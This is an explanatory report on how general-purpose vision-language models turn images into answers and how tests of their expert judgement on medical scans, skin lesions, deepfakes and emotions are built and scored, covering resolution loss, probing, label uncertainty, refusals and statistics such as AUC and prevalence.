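# General-purpose vision-language models on expert image judgement: medical scans, skin disease, deepfakes and emotion

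## How a vision-language model turns an image into a judgement

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes in images and text and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their developers train them for broad use, so the same model can transcribe a receipt, explain a chart or describe a holiday photograph. Researchers also test these general-purpose models on judgements that normally call for a specialist: reading a medical scan, diagnosing a skin lesion, spotting a deepfake (a synthetic image or video that passes for a real one) and naming the emotion on a face. They usually compare the results with those of human experts and of specialist models, which developers train or tune for a single field.

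A person who downloads a chest X-ray from a hospital's website can upload it to a chatbot and ask for a diagnosis. Within seconds, the chatbot returns a fluent paragraph that may name pneumonia or say that the lungs look clear. The image goes through several processing steps before that answer appears, and information can be lost at more than one of them.

### From pixels to text

The software first resizes the X-ray if it exceeds the model's limits, then cuts it into a grid of squares called patches, typically 14 to 32 pixels on a side. A vision encoder, which is a neural network trained on a very large number of pictures, turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers describing what each patch contains and how it relates to its surroundings. A much smaller network, called the projector, converts these vectors into the numerical form that the language model uses for tokens,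 the word fragments it uses to represent text. The language model then processes the converted patches and the user's question as one sequence and generates its answer one token at a time.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole chain as one formula. For an image x, a question q and an answer a,

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

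Here E is the encoder, P the projector, emb(q) the question in vector form and f the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible answer. In their experiment the encoder had about 400 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the projector 50 million and the language model, GLM-5.2, 743 billion. GLM-5.2 could not process images on its own. They gave it a fair ability to interpret them by training only the projector and leaving the other two parts unchanged. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about images, accuracy was 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them.

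Most developers train more than the projector. Alibaba first trained the encoder of its open model Qwen 2.5-VL to match pictures with their captions, then trained the encoder, projector and language model together on questions about images, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Whichever parts are trained, the patch vectors enter the language model's context like any other tokens.

Models also compress the images they receive. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, resizes every image to 896 × 896 pixels, cuts it into 4,096 patches, and averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Each token covers 56 × 56 pixels of the resized image. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges patches in blocks of four, which leaves one token for every 32 × 32 pixels, according to the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). The first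 Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 × 448 pixels, but its successors use more tokens for larger images, a change that *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) traces through the series.

The process described above is that of open models. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the image encoder of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The standard design is also no longer the only one. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares it with designs that have no separate encoder and feed raw image patches almost directly into the language model. How the chatbot processes the X-ray is therefore partly guesswork.

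### How this differs from a classifier

An older kind of program for reading the same X-ray is a classifier. Its developers choose a list of labels, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and train it on thousands of X-rays labelled this way. It returns one score per label. It cannot discuss the X-ray or name a disease outside its list, but its output is easy to check, and a hospital can choose the score above which a doctor takes a second look.

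A vision-language model returns text that may contain the right disease, a synonym, a hedged list of three candidates or a refusal, and evaluators have to decide which of these count as correct. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) tested chat models on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the name of the correct category. On the same photographs, GPT-4 Turbo scored 48.5% when the prompt asked an open question and 60.6% when the prompt listed the categories.

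The person with the X-ray is using the model zero-shot, meaning that the prompt contains an instruction and an image but no worked examples, and nobody has trained the model on this task. In few-shot use, the prompt also contains a few solved cases, such as eight films with their diagnoses. These examples don't change the model's parameters, so they have no effect on the next conversation. Fine-tuning does change the parameters. Developers train the model further on labelled films, which makes it somewhat more specialised. How much few-shot examples or fine-tuning improve the model's performance varies widely between fields.

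A model tested "zero-shot" may still have seen the test dataset in its original training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, tested MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, on five sets of skin photographs. It scored between 11% and 17% on four of them and 47% on the fifth, which had been part of its training data. The comparison is rough because the sets also differ in how many diagnoses they contain. Outsiders usually cannot compare results on seen and unseen datasets for a closed model.

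### What a small finding loses on the way in

Resizing an image can permanently destroy detail. In an invented but realistic example, a chest X-ray is 3,000 pixels tall and 2,500 wide, and each pixel covers 0.143 mm. A 6 mm lung nodule, a small round spot that is usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer, spans 6 ÷ 0.143, or about 42 pixels. If the software shrinks the X-ray to 1,024 pixels tall, the nodule shrinks to about 14 pixels, the width of a single patch in many encoders.

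Whether this happens depends on the model and even on a setting. OpenAI's developer guide, as it stood in October 2026, lets GPT-6 Astra take the film at full size by default, while a setting called "high" caps the image at 2,500 patches. Anthropic's *Vision* guide sets two limits for recent Claude models, 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 visual tokens. For nearly all photographs the token limit is the one that decides the final size, as Anthropic explains in its account of the resizing rule. Applied to the film above, the published rules give these results:

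| Model and setting | Height of film after resizing | Width of nodule | Width of one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3,000 px (unchanged) | 42 px | 32 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 1,730 px | 24 px | 32 px |
| Claude 4.7 and later | about 2,100 px | 29 px | 28 px |
| Earlier Claude models | about 1,200 px | 17 px | 28 px |
| GPT-4o | about 920 px | 13 px | not stated |

The loss was severe for the models in many published tests, but it is mild or absent for the newest models if the tester keeps the default settings. A model that missed small findings in a 2024 test may therefore have received an image too degraded to show them clearly.

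A nodule that fits inside one patch may still be detectable. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels holds 1,024 brightness values, and a good encoder can preserve much of that information. But a single vector has to represent both the nodule and any rib or blood vessel that crosses the same patch. Only tests on whole scans can establish how often models find nodules.

Resolution also seems to matter less than the arithmetic suggests, at least for some findings. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) compares Google's MedSigLIP, a medical encoder that works at 448 × 448 pixels, with an earlier Google model for chest X-rays that works at 1,280 × 1,280. MedSigLIP scored 2.0% higher on average across chest findings, though slightly lower for pneumonia, with an AUC of 0.864 against 0.881. AUC is the chance that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing. Better training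 can evidently compensate for much lower resolution. However, Pola reports in *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* that GPT-5.5 fell from 79.0% to 65.2% on the vision version of MMMU-Pro when the image detail setting went from automatic to low. The test was run by a company that sells access to models, and the questions in that version are printed inside the image, so small text probably accounts for much of the drop.

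Converting a scan for a chatbot also loses detail in brightness. Hospital equipment records scans at 12 to 16 bits per pixel, or 4,096 to 65,536 shades of grey. OpenAI and Anthropic both list PNG, JPEG, WebP and GIF as accepted formats, and a typical export to these keeps 8 bits, or 256 shades. Going from 12 bits to 8 merges every sixteen neighbouring shades into one, unless the person exporting the scan selects a narrower band of brightness and discards the detail outside it. A radiologist at a workstation can move that band to look at lung, then bone, then soft tissue, but the chatbot receives only the version that was saved.

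Neither company's models receive a file's metadata. In a hospital file, the metadata records how many millimetres each pixel covers, and without that figure the model cannot reliably tell that 42 pixels are 6 mm. Size is one of the main factors in deciding whether a nodule needs follow-up.

### When the encoder has the information and the answer does not

Even if the nodule reaches the encoder intact, the written answer can miss it. Several studies over the past three years have found that open models hold visual information internally that their answers don't reflect.

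Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether information is present at a given point inside the model. They freeze the model, collect the vectors at that point, and train a very simple classifier on them. If a classifier this simple can pick out the right answer, the information was present there in a form that is easy to extract.

An early study by Zhang and colleagues in 2024 found that chat models classified ImageNet images much less accurately than CLIP, a type of encoder that matches images to text and that many of the chat models contain. GPT-4 Turbo scored 60.6%, against 79.2% for the best CLIP-type model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model built around a CLIP encoder, reached only 47.6%, even with the most favourable method of extracting an answer. Yet a linear probe on LLaVA's last layer reached 77.1%, which shows that the layer contained information about the category that the model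 failed to use in its answers. Zhang and colleagues attributed the failure to training data, because the models did worst on categories that were rare in their training, and fine-tuning on ImageNet closed the gap.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested models on visual tasks that need hardly any knowledge. One task shows two images of the same scene and asks which of four marked points in the second matches a point in the first. Comparing the encoder's patch vectors directly solved 81.9% of these, while the full model built on that encoder solved 17.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On judging which of two objects is nearer, the encoder scored 88.7% and the full model 65.3%, though this comparison is less clean because the researchers had trained an extra component to read depth from the encoder. The visual information was largely preserved through the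 projector and the language model's layers. Tuning the prompt barely helped, and fine-tuning the language model helped most. Before that fine-tuning, the models' answers followed much the same pattern whether they were given a real image or a blank one. Fu and colleagues concluded that the language model was the bottleneck.

Those models were small by the standards of 2026, and matching dots is very different from medical diagnosis, but the same gap has appeared in medical models. Wang and colleagues used MedGemma's own encoder to pick the diagnosis whose name lay closest to the image, with no training on the task. They found that adding MedGemma's language model, which has four billion parameters, made the diagnoses worse. The encoder alone beat the full model on all four sets of skin photographs where they ran the comparison, by an average of 10.26 percentage points. On one set, the encoder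 scored 28.4% and the full model 16.7%, both poor results.

*MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) reports even larger gaps between prompting and probing on multiple-choice questions about medical images. Gemma's 4-billion-parameter version averaged 57.1% when prompted and 79.5% when probed. The 27-billion version averaged 69.0% and 82.0%, so probing cut the larger model's lead from 11.9 points to 2.5. These results deserve some caution because the probe learned from up to 1,000 labelled examples, while the prompted models had none. The probe also used a vector from the end of the prompt, where image, question and answer options are already mixed together. Some of what it learned may therefore be patterns in the dataset, such as which kinds of answer tend to be right, that have little to do with what the image shows.

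Other work using different methods supports the same conclusion. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), probes could read the slant of a textured surface from the encoder, so the paper traces models' failures at judging slant to the interface between vision and language. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, raised the accuracy of several open model families without further training by masking images to highlight the regions that the models' deeper layers already attended to.

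Lee and colleagues froze both the encoder and GLM-5.2 and trained only the small projector between them, on 1,000 examples of a task. Accuracy rose from 26.2% to 56.4% on matching points between images, the kind of task on which Fu and colleagues' models had collapsed. Because the language model itself was unchanged, this gain suggests that the problem lies at least partly in the form in which the vectors reach it. Zhang and colleagues had seen something similar on ImageNet, where training the projector was enough to bring LLaVA level with its encoder. But on judging which of two surfaces is darker, Lee and colleagues' method changed accuracy on new examples by less than four percentage points.

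The encoder can also cause errors. Earlier work by Tong and colleagues traced basic visual mistakes in GPT-4V and similar models to the CLIP encoder. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, by Takishita, Gala and colleagues, argues that a strong language model can make up for weak visual features, which is the reverse of the pattern above. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026) offers a sensible way to locate the problem in a given case, which is to probe the frozen encoder first. If the probe cannot separate sick from healthy, the encoder gives the language side little useful information for further training. If it can, the errors arise after the encoder.

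That procedure requires access to the model's internals. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can run it on the models most people use, so outsiders can't tell where an error by the chatbot with the X-ray arose. Neither a wrong answer nor a fluent description of the lungs shows whether the model's encoder registered the disease.

### GPT-4V and the start of zero-shot testing

OpenAI released GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in September 2023. Until then, testing a general-purpose model on expert images had mostly meant downloading and running an open model. With GPT-4V, a doctor could type a question about a set of scans and count the right answers, without a training set or programming. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) recommends "The Dawn of LMMs", a broad early study of the model by Microsoft researchers, for its practical observations.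 Many zero-shot evaluations in radiology, dermatology and other expert fields followed.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document released with the model, reports errors found by medically trained testers who were looking for failures. The model sometimes read a medical image correctly, then misread it when asked the same question again. It also mixed up left and right. By convention, a scan shows the patient as if facing the viewer, so the right side of the picture is the patient's left, and a model that does not apply this convention can place a disease in the wrong lung. OpenAI concluded that the model was not "fit for performing any medical function" and should not replace professional advice, diagnosis or treatment. It also warned against using GPT-4V to detect disinformation or to verify whether something is true.

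OpenAI went further with images of people and trained the model to refuse some requests. GPT-4V declined to identify people, to state traits such as age or race, and to make what OpenAI calls ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions the picture cannot support. If asked for the personality type of a person in a photograph, it was supposed to say that it could not help. In OpenAI's internal tests, it refused all requests of this kind. OpenAI listed as an open question whether models should infer emotion, gender or race from images of people. This made emotion recognition harder to test, because a refusal may reflect policy rather than inability.

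OpenAI gave more than a thousand early users access before the release and sampled their requests from July and August 2023. The sample included requests to diagnose conditions and recommend treatments, and attempts to read sentiment or state of health from pictures of people.

Similar warnings remained in place after the model was retired. In late 2026 OpenAI still stated in its developer guide that its models were unsuitable for interpreting specialised medical images such as CT scans. Anthropic stated in its own guide that Claude is not designed to interpret complex scans such as CTs or MRIs and cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated.

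## How a test is built and scored

Those warnings leave open how often the models get an image wrong. To measure this, researchers show a model images with known answers and count how many it gets right, usually reporting the result as a single percentage. They make several decisions along the way, and some of these can change the percentage by more than the difference between a good model and a poor one.

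### Choosing the cases

A hospital team could test a model on pneumonia with 100 X-rays of pneumonia from its archive and 100 X-rays from healthy people. Suppose the model catches 95% of obvious pneumonias and 60% of faint ones. If nine in ten of the team's pneumonias are obvious, the model will catch 91.5% of them. In an emergency department where only four in ten are obvious, the same model will catch 74%.

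This is spectrum bias, the distortion that arises when test cases are easier, harder or more clear-cut than those met in use. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of how such studies go wrong, describes its usual form as a contrast between "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". The review cites an analysis of 184 diagnostic studies by Lijmer et al., in which designs that recruited patients and healthy controls separately overestimated performance about threefold. (The factor applies to an odds ratio, so it does not mean that anyone's accuracy tripled.)

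Tests of language models are prone to the same problem. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, a systematic review in oral and maxillofacial pathology, rated 15 of 16 studies at high risk of bias in patient selection because researchers had used whatever cases were available, restricted the range of diagnoses or left out ambiguous cases.

The direction of the bias can be hard to guess. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested ten models on 360 teaching cases from Eurorad, a public collection, and 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. OpenAI's o3 did better on the teaching cases, averaging 1.14 points out of 3 compared with 0.79 on the routine ones, even though rare diseases made up 45.6% of the teaching cases and 8.6% of the routine ones. The open model InternVL3-78B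 did worse on the teaching cases, averaging 0.48 compared with 0.75. As a result, o3 led it by 0.66 points on the teaching cases but by only 0.04 on the routine ones.

All ten models did slightly worse when Wu and colleagues translated the Chinese histories into English, so language does not seem to be the reason. Some models may have been trained on Eurorad's public cases. The two sets also differ in the number of images and the length of the histories, and the team could not separate these possible causes.

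After choosing the patients, a team must choose the images. In the same study, radiologists picked the most informative slices of each scan, which is itself part of making a diagnosis. Eight models were also tested on frames sampled from the whole scan, at the higher of two sampling rates, and all eight scored lower than they did on the hand-picked slices. Some benchmarks are designed to produce lower scores. RadLE, for example, uses radiology cases selected for their difficulty.

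### Where the reference label comes from

Every image in a test needs a reference label, the answer the test counts as correct. Many papers call this label the "ground truth". *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) points out that "reference standard" is the preferred term in current reporting guidance where labels can be uncertain. The degree of uncertainty varies widely across the fields this report covers.

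Deepfake tests have the most reliable labels. Pirogov (2025), in *Visual Language Models as Zero-Shot Deepfake Detectors*, tested models on 30,000 real celebrity photographs and 30,000 fakes that a face-swapping program had made from the same collection, so nobody had to judge which were fake. Such a set is narrow, though, because every fake comes from one program.

For skin cancer, the label usually comes from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. The great advantage is that the label doesn't come from the photograph. But it is still a human judgement, and *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) notes that agreement in dermatology is only moderate even with microscopic examination. Doctors also rarely cut out a mole that looks harmless, so a test set with only biopsy labels contains too many suspicious-looking moles.

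Chest X-rays rarely have such an outside check. Their labels come either from radiologists who look at the image again for the study, or from findings that software or a person extracts from the original written report. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of label on 650 examinations from Cambridge. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without the reports and, separately, the reports without the images. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Across 12 findings, 59% of positive image labels had a negative report label, and 40% of positive report labels had a negative image label.

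The report labels were much more repeatable. Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. If each annotator marks a finding in 10% of cases, chance alone gives 82% agreement, so an observed 90% yields a kappa of only 0.44. On the four commonest findings, kappa between the two readers of the reports was 0.80 to 0.94. Between the two readers of the images it ranged from 0.67 for fluid around the lung down to 0.15 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

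The report labels are not necessarily better, because two people can agree perfectly on what a report says even when it leaves out something visible or includes something its writer knew only from the patient's history. The choice of label also changed which models looked best. Among specialist models that the team had fine-tuned on X-rays paired with reports, the atelectasis rankings under the two sets of labels were close to unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.21 (1 means the same order).

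Emotion labels usually come from annotators' votes. *Crowdsourcing in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2019) compared simple voting with a more elaborate way of combining rankings, and both gave the same top three emotions. This suggests that the labels don't depend much on how votes are counted, but it doesn't settle the dispute over whether votes about a face can establish what the person felt.

Many tests take their labels from several kinds of source. In Wu and colleagues' hospital set, some labels come from biopsies, some from senior radiologists and some from laboratory results or discharge summaries, so the average score combines cases whose labels are not equally reliable.

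### How label errors cap the score

Suppose a test has 1,000 images and 100 of its labels are wrong. A model that is right about every patient will match 900 labels and score 90%. A model that scores 95% must be reproducing some of the wrong labels.

Wrong labels also shrink the differences between models. On a yes-or-no question, if a share e of labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a gets a measured accuracy of

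a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

because it gains a point whenever it and the label are wrong together. With e at 10%, the perfect model scores 90% and a model that is really right 80% of the time scores 74%. A true gap of 20 points has become 16.

In practice nobody knows which labels are wrong, but a panel's disagreements suggest where the errors might be. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simple model in which the label is a majority vote. If a share p of experts votes with the majority, another expert from the same population should match the label with probability p. When a panel splits three to two on an X-ray, even an excellent radiologist can expect to match the label only 60% of the time.

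One study used 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. Five radiologists supplied the labels, and three others were scored against them for comparison. The three averaged 95% accuracy on findings where the panel of five was unanimous and 63% where it split three to two. For spotting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the three radiologists scored 98% on the unanimous X-rays, while the vision-language models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 both scored 72%. On the split X-rays, the radiologists scored 67%, GPT-5.1 60% and Gemini 3 62%. A test made up mostly of disputed X-rays would have hidden most of the gap between the models and the radiologists.

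In dermatology, the gap between a model and doctors can also disappear when the expert panel disagrees, but it doesn't always. Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the top three. Where the panel of dermatologists agreed unanimously, a specialist model scored 82% and the comparison dermatologists 92%. Where the panel disagreed completely, the model scored 63% and the dermatologists 62%. In a second group of patients, however, the dermatologists kept an 11-point lead even when the panel disagreed completely.

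A model can also score higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other. A program that always predicted the majority opinion would match every label, including those decided by three votes to two, and Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which models outscored humans on uncertain labels. But predicting the experts' vote is not quite the same as identifying what is in the chest. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes the related point that 94% accuracy against contestable labels does not mean that a system's outputs match clinical reality 94% of the time.

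*Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, a study of the Japanese radiology board examination, excluded every question on which its radiologists did not agree unanimously. Dropping disputed cases raises the ceiling on scores, but it also reintroduces spectrum bias, because the cases experts disagree about are often the ones where a doctor would want a second opinion. It seems better to keep all the cases and report the results separately by how far the panel agreed, as Elangovan and colleagues propose.

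### The prompt and the refusals

A model's score depends on the prompt as well as the model. Pirogov found that GPT-4o needed more prompting than the open model InstructBLIP to answer with a plain yes or no. He asked InstructBLIP "Is this photo real?" but gave GPT-4o a long instruction, mostly in capitals, which said that it was an award-winning deepfake expert and must never explain itself. This was reasonable, but any comparison between the two models also reflects the difference in prompts.

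The prompt also affects how often a model answers. Jia, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT Detect DeepFakes?*, tested GPT-4V with seven prompts on 1,000 generated faces. They calculated accuracy only on the faces for which the model gave an answer. In the last column below, every refusal counts as an error.

| What the prompt asked | Refused | Accuracy, refusals left out | Accuracy, refusals as errors |
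|---|---|---|---|
| Is this AI-generated? Yes or no | 60.2% | 97.5% | 38.8% |
| Is this a real image? Yes or no | 66.9% | 94.9% | 31.4% |
| Is this real or AI-generated? | 95.8% | 88.1% | 3.7% |
| Are there synthesis artefacts? If so, where? | 4.7% | 83.8% | 79.9% |
| Which artefacts from this list of ten? | 33.1% | 86.5% | 57.9% |
| How probable is it that this is AI-generated (or real)? | 100% | none | 0% |

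The first prompt has the highest accuracy under one scoring rule, but under the other its accuracy is less than half that of the fourth prompt. Neither rule suits every purpose. A refusal is a failure for someone who needs an answer about each image. If refused images go to a human examiner, a refusal does far less harm than a confident mistake, and scoring that takes the model's confidence into account can reflect this. A study should at least report the refusal rate alongside the accuracy. All the faces in this comparison were fake, so a model that answered "fake" every time would have scored 100%.

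### Answer formats, guessing and grading

The answer format determines what a model would score by guessing. With L equally likely options, chance level is 1/L, which is 50% for yes or no, 25% for four options and 20% for five. A score of 60% is therefore much weaker on a two-way question than on a four-way one. One way to compare them is to calculate how much of the distance from chance to perfection the model has covered:

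(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

This gives 20% for the two-way question and 47% for the four-way one. The chance level for a free-text diagnosis is close to zero. *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology* (Lu, Cheng and Gopalan, 2026) mixed written answers with multiple choice, so its overall scores have no single chance level.

Free-text answers remove most of the guessing, but someone has to grade them. Wu and colleagues asked for five diagnoses in order of likelihood. For a patient with hereditary swelling of the small bowel, "angioedema" earned 1 point, "hereditary angioedema" 2, and the full diagnosis with its location and cause 3. They multiplied the points by 1.0 for a diagnosis in first place, 0.8 in second, and so on down to 0.2 in fifth, and kept the highest result. A full diagnosis in fourth place (3 × 0.4 = 1.2)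 scores higher than "angioedema" alone in first (1.0). They also report top-5 accuracy, which counts any of these three answers as correct wherever it appears on the list, so the same response can score poorly on the first measure and fairly well on the second.

Two radiologists graded the answers without knowing which model had written each one, and their agreement on 50 trial cases had a kappa of 0.78. *The performance of large language models in dentomaxillofacial radiology*, a systematic review of models that read dental and jaw images, found less careful grading in some studies, which relied on a single assessor or did not adequately describe the graders' qualifications.

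### Sensitivity, specificity and the curve

Accuracy alone can mislead on yes-or-no questions because it doesn't separate missed cases from false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the model identifies, and specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly rules out. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

Overall accuracy can mislead when a test has unequal numbers of real and fake images. Jia and colleagues' main test contained 1,000 real faces and 2,000 unprocessed fakes. GPT-4V correctly identified 88.4% of the fakes but only 51.2% of the real faces, while Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly identified 46.7% of the fakes and 83.3% of the real faces. If every image counts equally, GPT-4V's accuracy is 76.0% and Gemini's is 58.9%, which is worse than the 66.7% that a program would score by always answering "fake". Balanced accuracy, the average of the rates for fakes and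 real faces, is 69.8% for GPT-4V, 65.0% for Gemini and 50% for the program. Most of GPT-4V's 17-point lead in overall accuracy came from the test having twice as many fakes as real faces.

The two models may have differed less in skill than in how readily they said "fake". Yes-or-no answers can't separate the two, because they give each model only one pair of sensitivity and specificity, called an operating point. If the model gives each image a score, as a classifier does, the evaluator can choose the threshold above which an image counts as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also mislabels more real faces. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. A bank that checks customers' selfies needs such a curve to decide how many fakes it will let through to avoid turning away real customers.

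This area is the AUC described earlier, the chance that a random fake image scores higher than a random real one. If the only scores are yes and no, and ties count as half, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy.

Jia and colleagues scored each image by asking the model the same question five times and averaging the answers, with yes as 1 and no as 0. This allows only six possible scores, so the ROC curve is coarse, but it still showed that the models were closer in performance than their accuracies suggested. On one of the two kinds of fake, GPT-4V had an AUC of 0.772 and Gemini 0.766.

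Pirogov's method needs one query but also access to the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible first tokens of its answer. In his example, the probabilities of "yes" and "Yes" add up to 0.20 and those of "no" and "No" to 0.65. Since the question was whether the photo is real, the score for "fake" is

0.65 / (0.65 + 0.20) ≈ 0.76

With these scores, InstructBLIP reached an AUC of 0.813, and its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 75.3%. The 75.3% is somewhat inflated, because Pirogov chose the best of nine thresholds for each model using the same images on which he reported accuracy. For GPT-4o he had only the written answers, so he could report an accuracy of 69.2% but no AUC.

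### What a positive answer is worth

Even when a model has high sensitivity and specificity, most of its positive results can be wrong if the condition is rare among the cases it judges. The share of those cases that have the condition is called prevalence. The table shows results for a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 cases.

| Positive cases in 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of positive answers that are right |
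|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

In the last row the model still catches nine of the ten true cases. But 990 people are healthy, a tenth of them get a false alarm, and the 99 false alarms swamp the nine true ones. In general, for sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence m, the share of positive answers that are right is

m·s / (m·s + (1 − m)(1 − c))

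Many tests use half positive and half negative cases, while screening programmes and social media feeds contain far fewer positives. If 90% of a model's "yes" answers are correct on such a test, that figure is a poor guide to how often they would be correct in those settings. Plain accuracy can also mislead when positives are rare, since a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate when 1 case in 100 is positive. Fytas and colleagues used AUC because a change in prevalence alone does not alter it. For the same reason, a user can't judge from a high AUC alone how far to trust a positive answer.

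### Small samples

Even a well-designed test can give a misleading score by luck. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. With 100 questions, the chance of getting at least 80 right is practically zero.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. For an accuracy p measured on n cases, a 95% interval extends roughly

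1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

on either side. Lu and colleagues report 75.5% for ChatGPT-5.1 on 208 questions, with an interval from 69.2% to 80.8%. Many studies are smaller. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* reviewed 109 studies that tested language models on radiology cases and found a median of 134 cases. At that size, a score of 75% could plausibly mean anything from 68% to 82%.

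Leading models often differ by less than this. On the 233 questions from the Japanese board examination, o3 scored 72%, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 70%, a gap of about five questions. When two models answer the same questions, a paired test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, is more sensitive than comparing two intervals, but a gap of five questions is too small for it to distinguish the models reliably.

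Sensitivity is usually less certain than accuracy because it is calculated from the positive cases alone. If a test of 100 patients includes ten with the disease and the model catches nine, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 56% to almost 100%. In Elangovan and colleagues' study, the panel was unanimous about whether the heart was enlarged on 162 X-rays. Gemini 3 had an F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and the share of positive answers that are right) of 0.35 on these, against 0.70 for the radiologists, but only six of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart. The study's result for devices is much stronger evidence because its 345 X-rays were split almost evenly between positive and negative cases.

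### The humans in the comparison

A claim that a model matches experts depends on which experts took part and what information they were given. The CheXpert comparison used three radiologists who had not helped make the labels. Radiologists who had would have an advantage, because their own votes helped set the correct answers. For a large mammography dataset without independent readers, Elangovan and colleagues simulated one by picking at random from the panel's labels. This simulated reader always scores 100% on unanimous cases, so any model that makes an error on them will look worse.

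Many tests show radiologists only the image, which can put them at a disadvantage because they normally know why the patient came in. The senior radiologist in Fytas and colleagues' study attributed many of the disagreements to the missing history, which often helps to distinguish infection from other causes of a white patch on the lung. Because radiologists seldom read images without a history, a model that matches them on such a test may not match them in ordinary practice.

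### What a study should disclose

Readers can allow for most of these choices if a study reports them. STARD-AI, a guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy that involve AI, lists what to report. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a development process with more than 240 participants. The guideline has 40 items, of which 14 are new and 4 are revised from the 2015 guideline for diagnostic tests in general, according to the form that the *AUDIT-AI* project filled in.

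Under STARD-AI, researchers should report whether the cases formed a consecutive, random or convenience series, who annotated them and with what experience, and whether the dataset reflects how common the condition is among the intended patients. They should also describe the AI test in enough detail for others to repeat it, which for a chatbot has to include the model version, the settings and the exact prompt. They should state whether they fixed their cut-offs in advance, and Pirogov's best-of-nine thresholds would count as exploratory under this rule. They should also explain how they handled indeterminate results, which would cover refusals. The guideline was written for medicine, but nearly all of this applies equally well to deepfakes and emotions.

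Wu and colleagues disclose many details of their test, including dates, selection rules, exact model versions, the source of each kind of label and confidence intervals. Using a reporting checklist does not guarantee full disclosure, however. In one team's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the entries for intended sample size and for the analysis of errors and fairness are blank.

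A table comparing the model's answers with the reference labels may be the most useful item for a reader. Anyone can use it to work out sensitivity and specificity, then redo the prevalence calculation for their own clinic. Of the 109 radiology studies, 88 reported accuracy and only 14 reported sensitivity and specificity. For some studies the omission was reasonable, because the task of naming one disease out of hundreds has no single sensitivity.

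## Naming the disease in a selected medical image

A radiology quiz usually asks the model to name one disease out of hundreds. A radiologist has already picked the few images that show the problem, and the question often adds the patient's age and a symptom. The model does not have to search several hundred slices for an abnormality, and it rarely sees a healthy patient, because a normal scan makes a poor quiz question. Researchers have tested each generation of models since GPT-4V on such questions, so progress is fairly easy to follow, though only on this one part of a radiologist's work.

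### Quiz cases from GPT-4 to o1

The first strong results came from text. *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro* describes a study by Ueda et al. in which GPT-4 solved 170 of 313 cases (54%) from "Diagnosis Please", the journal *Radiology*'s monthly quiz for specialists. But GPT-4 had received the patient's history and a written description of the findings, so a radiologist had already examined the images.

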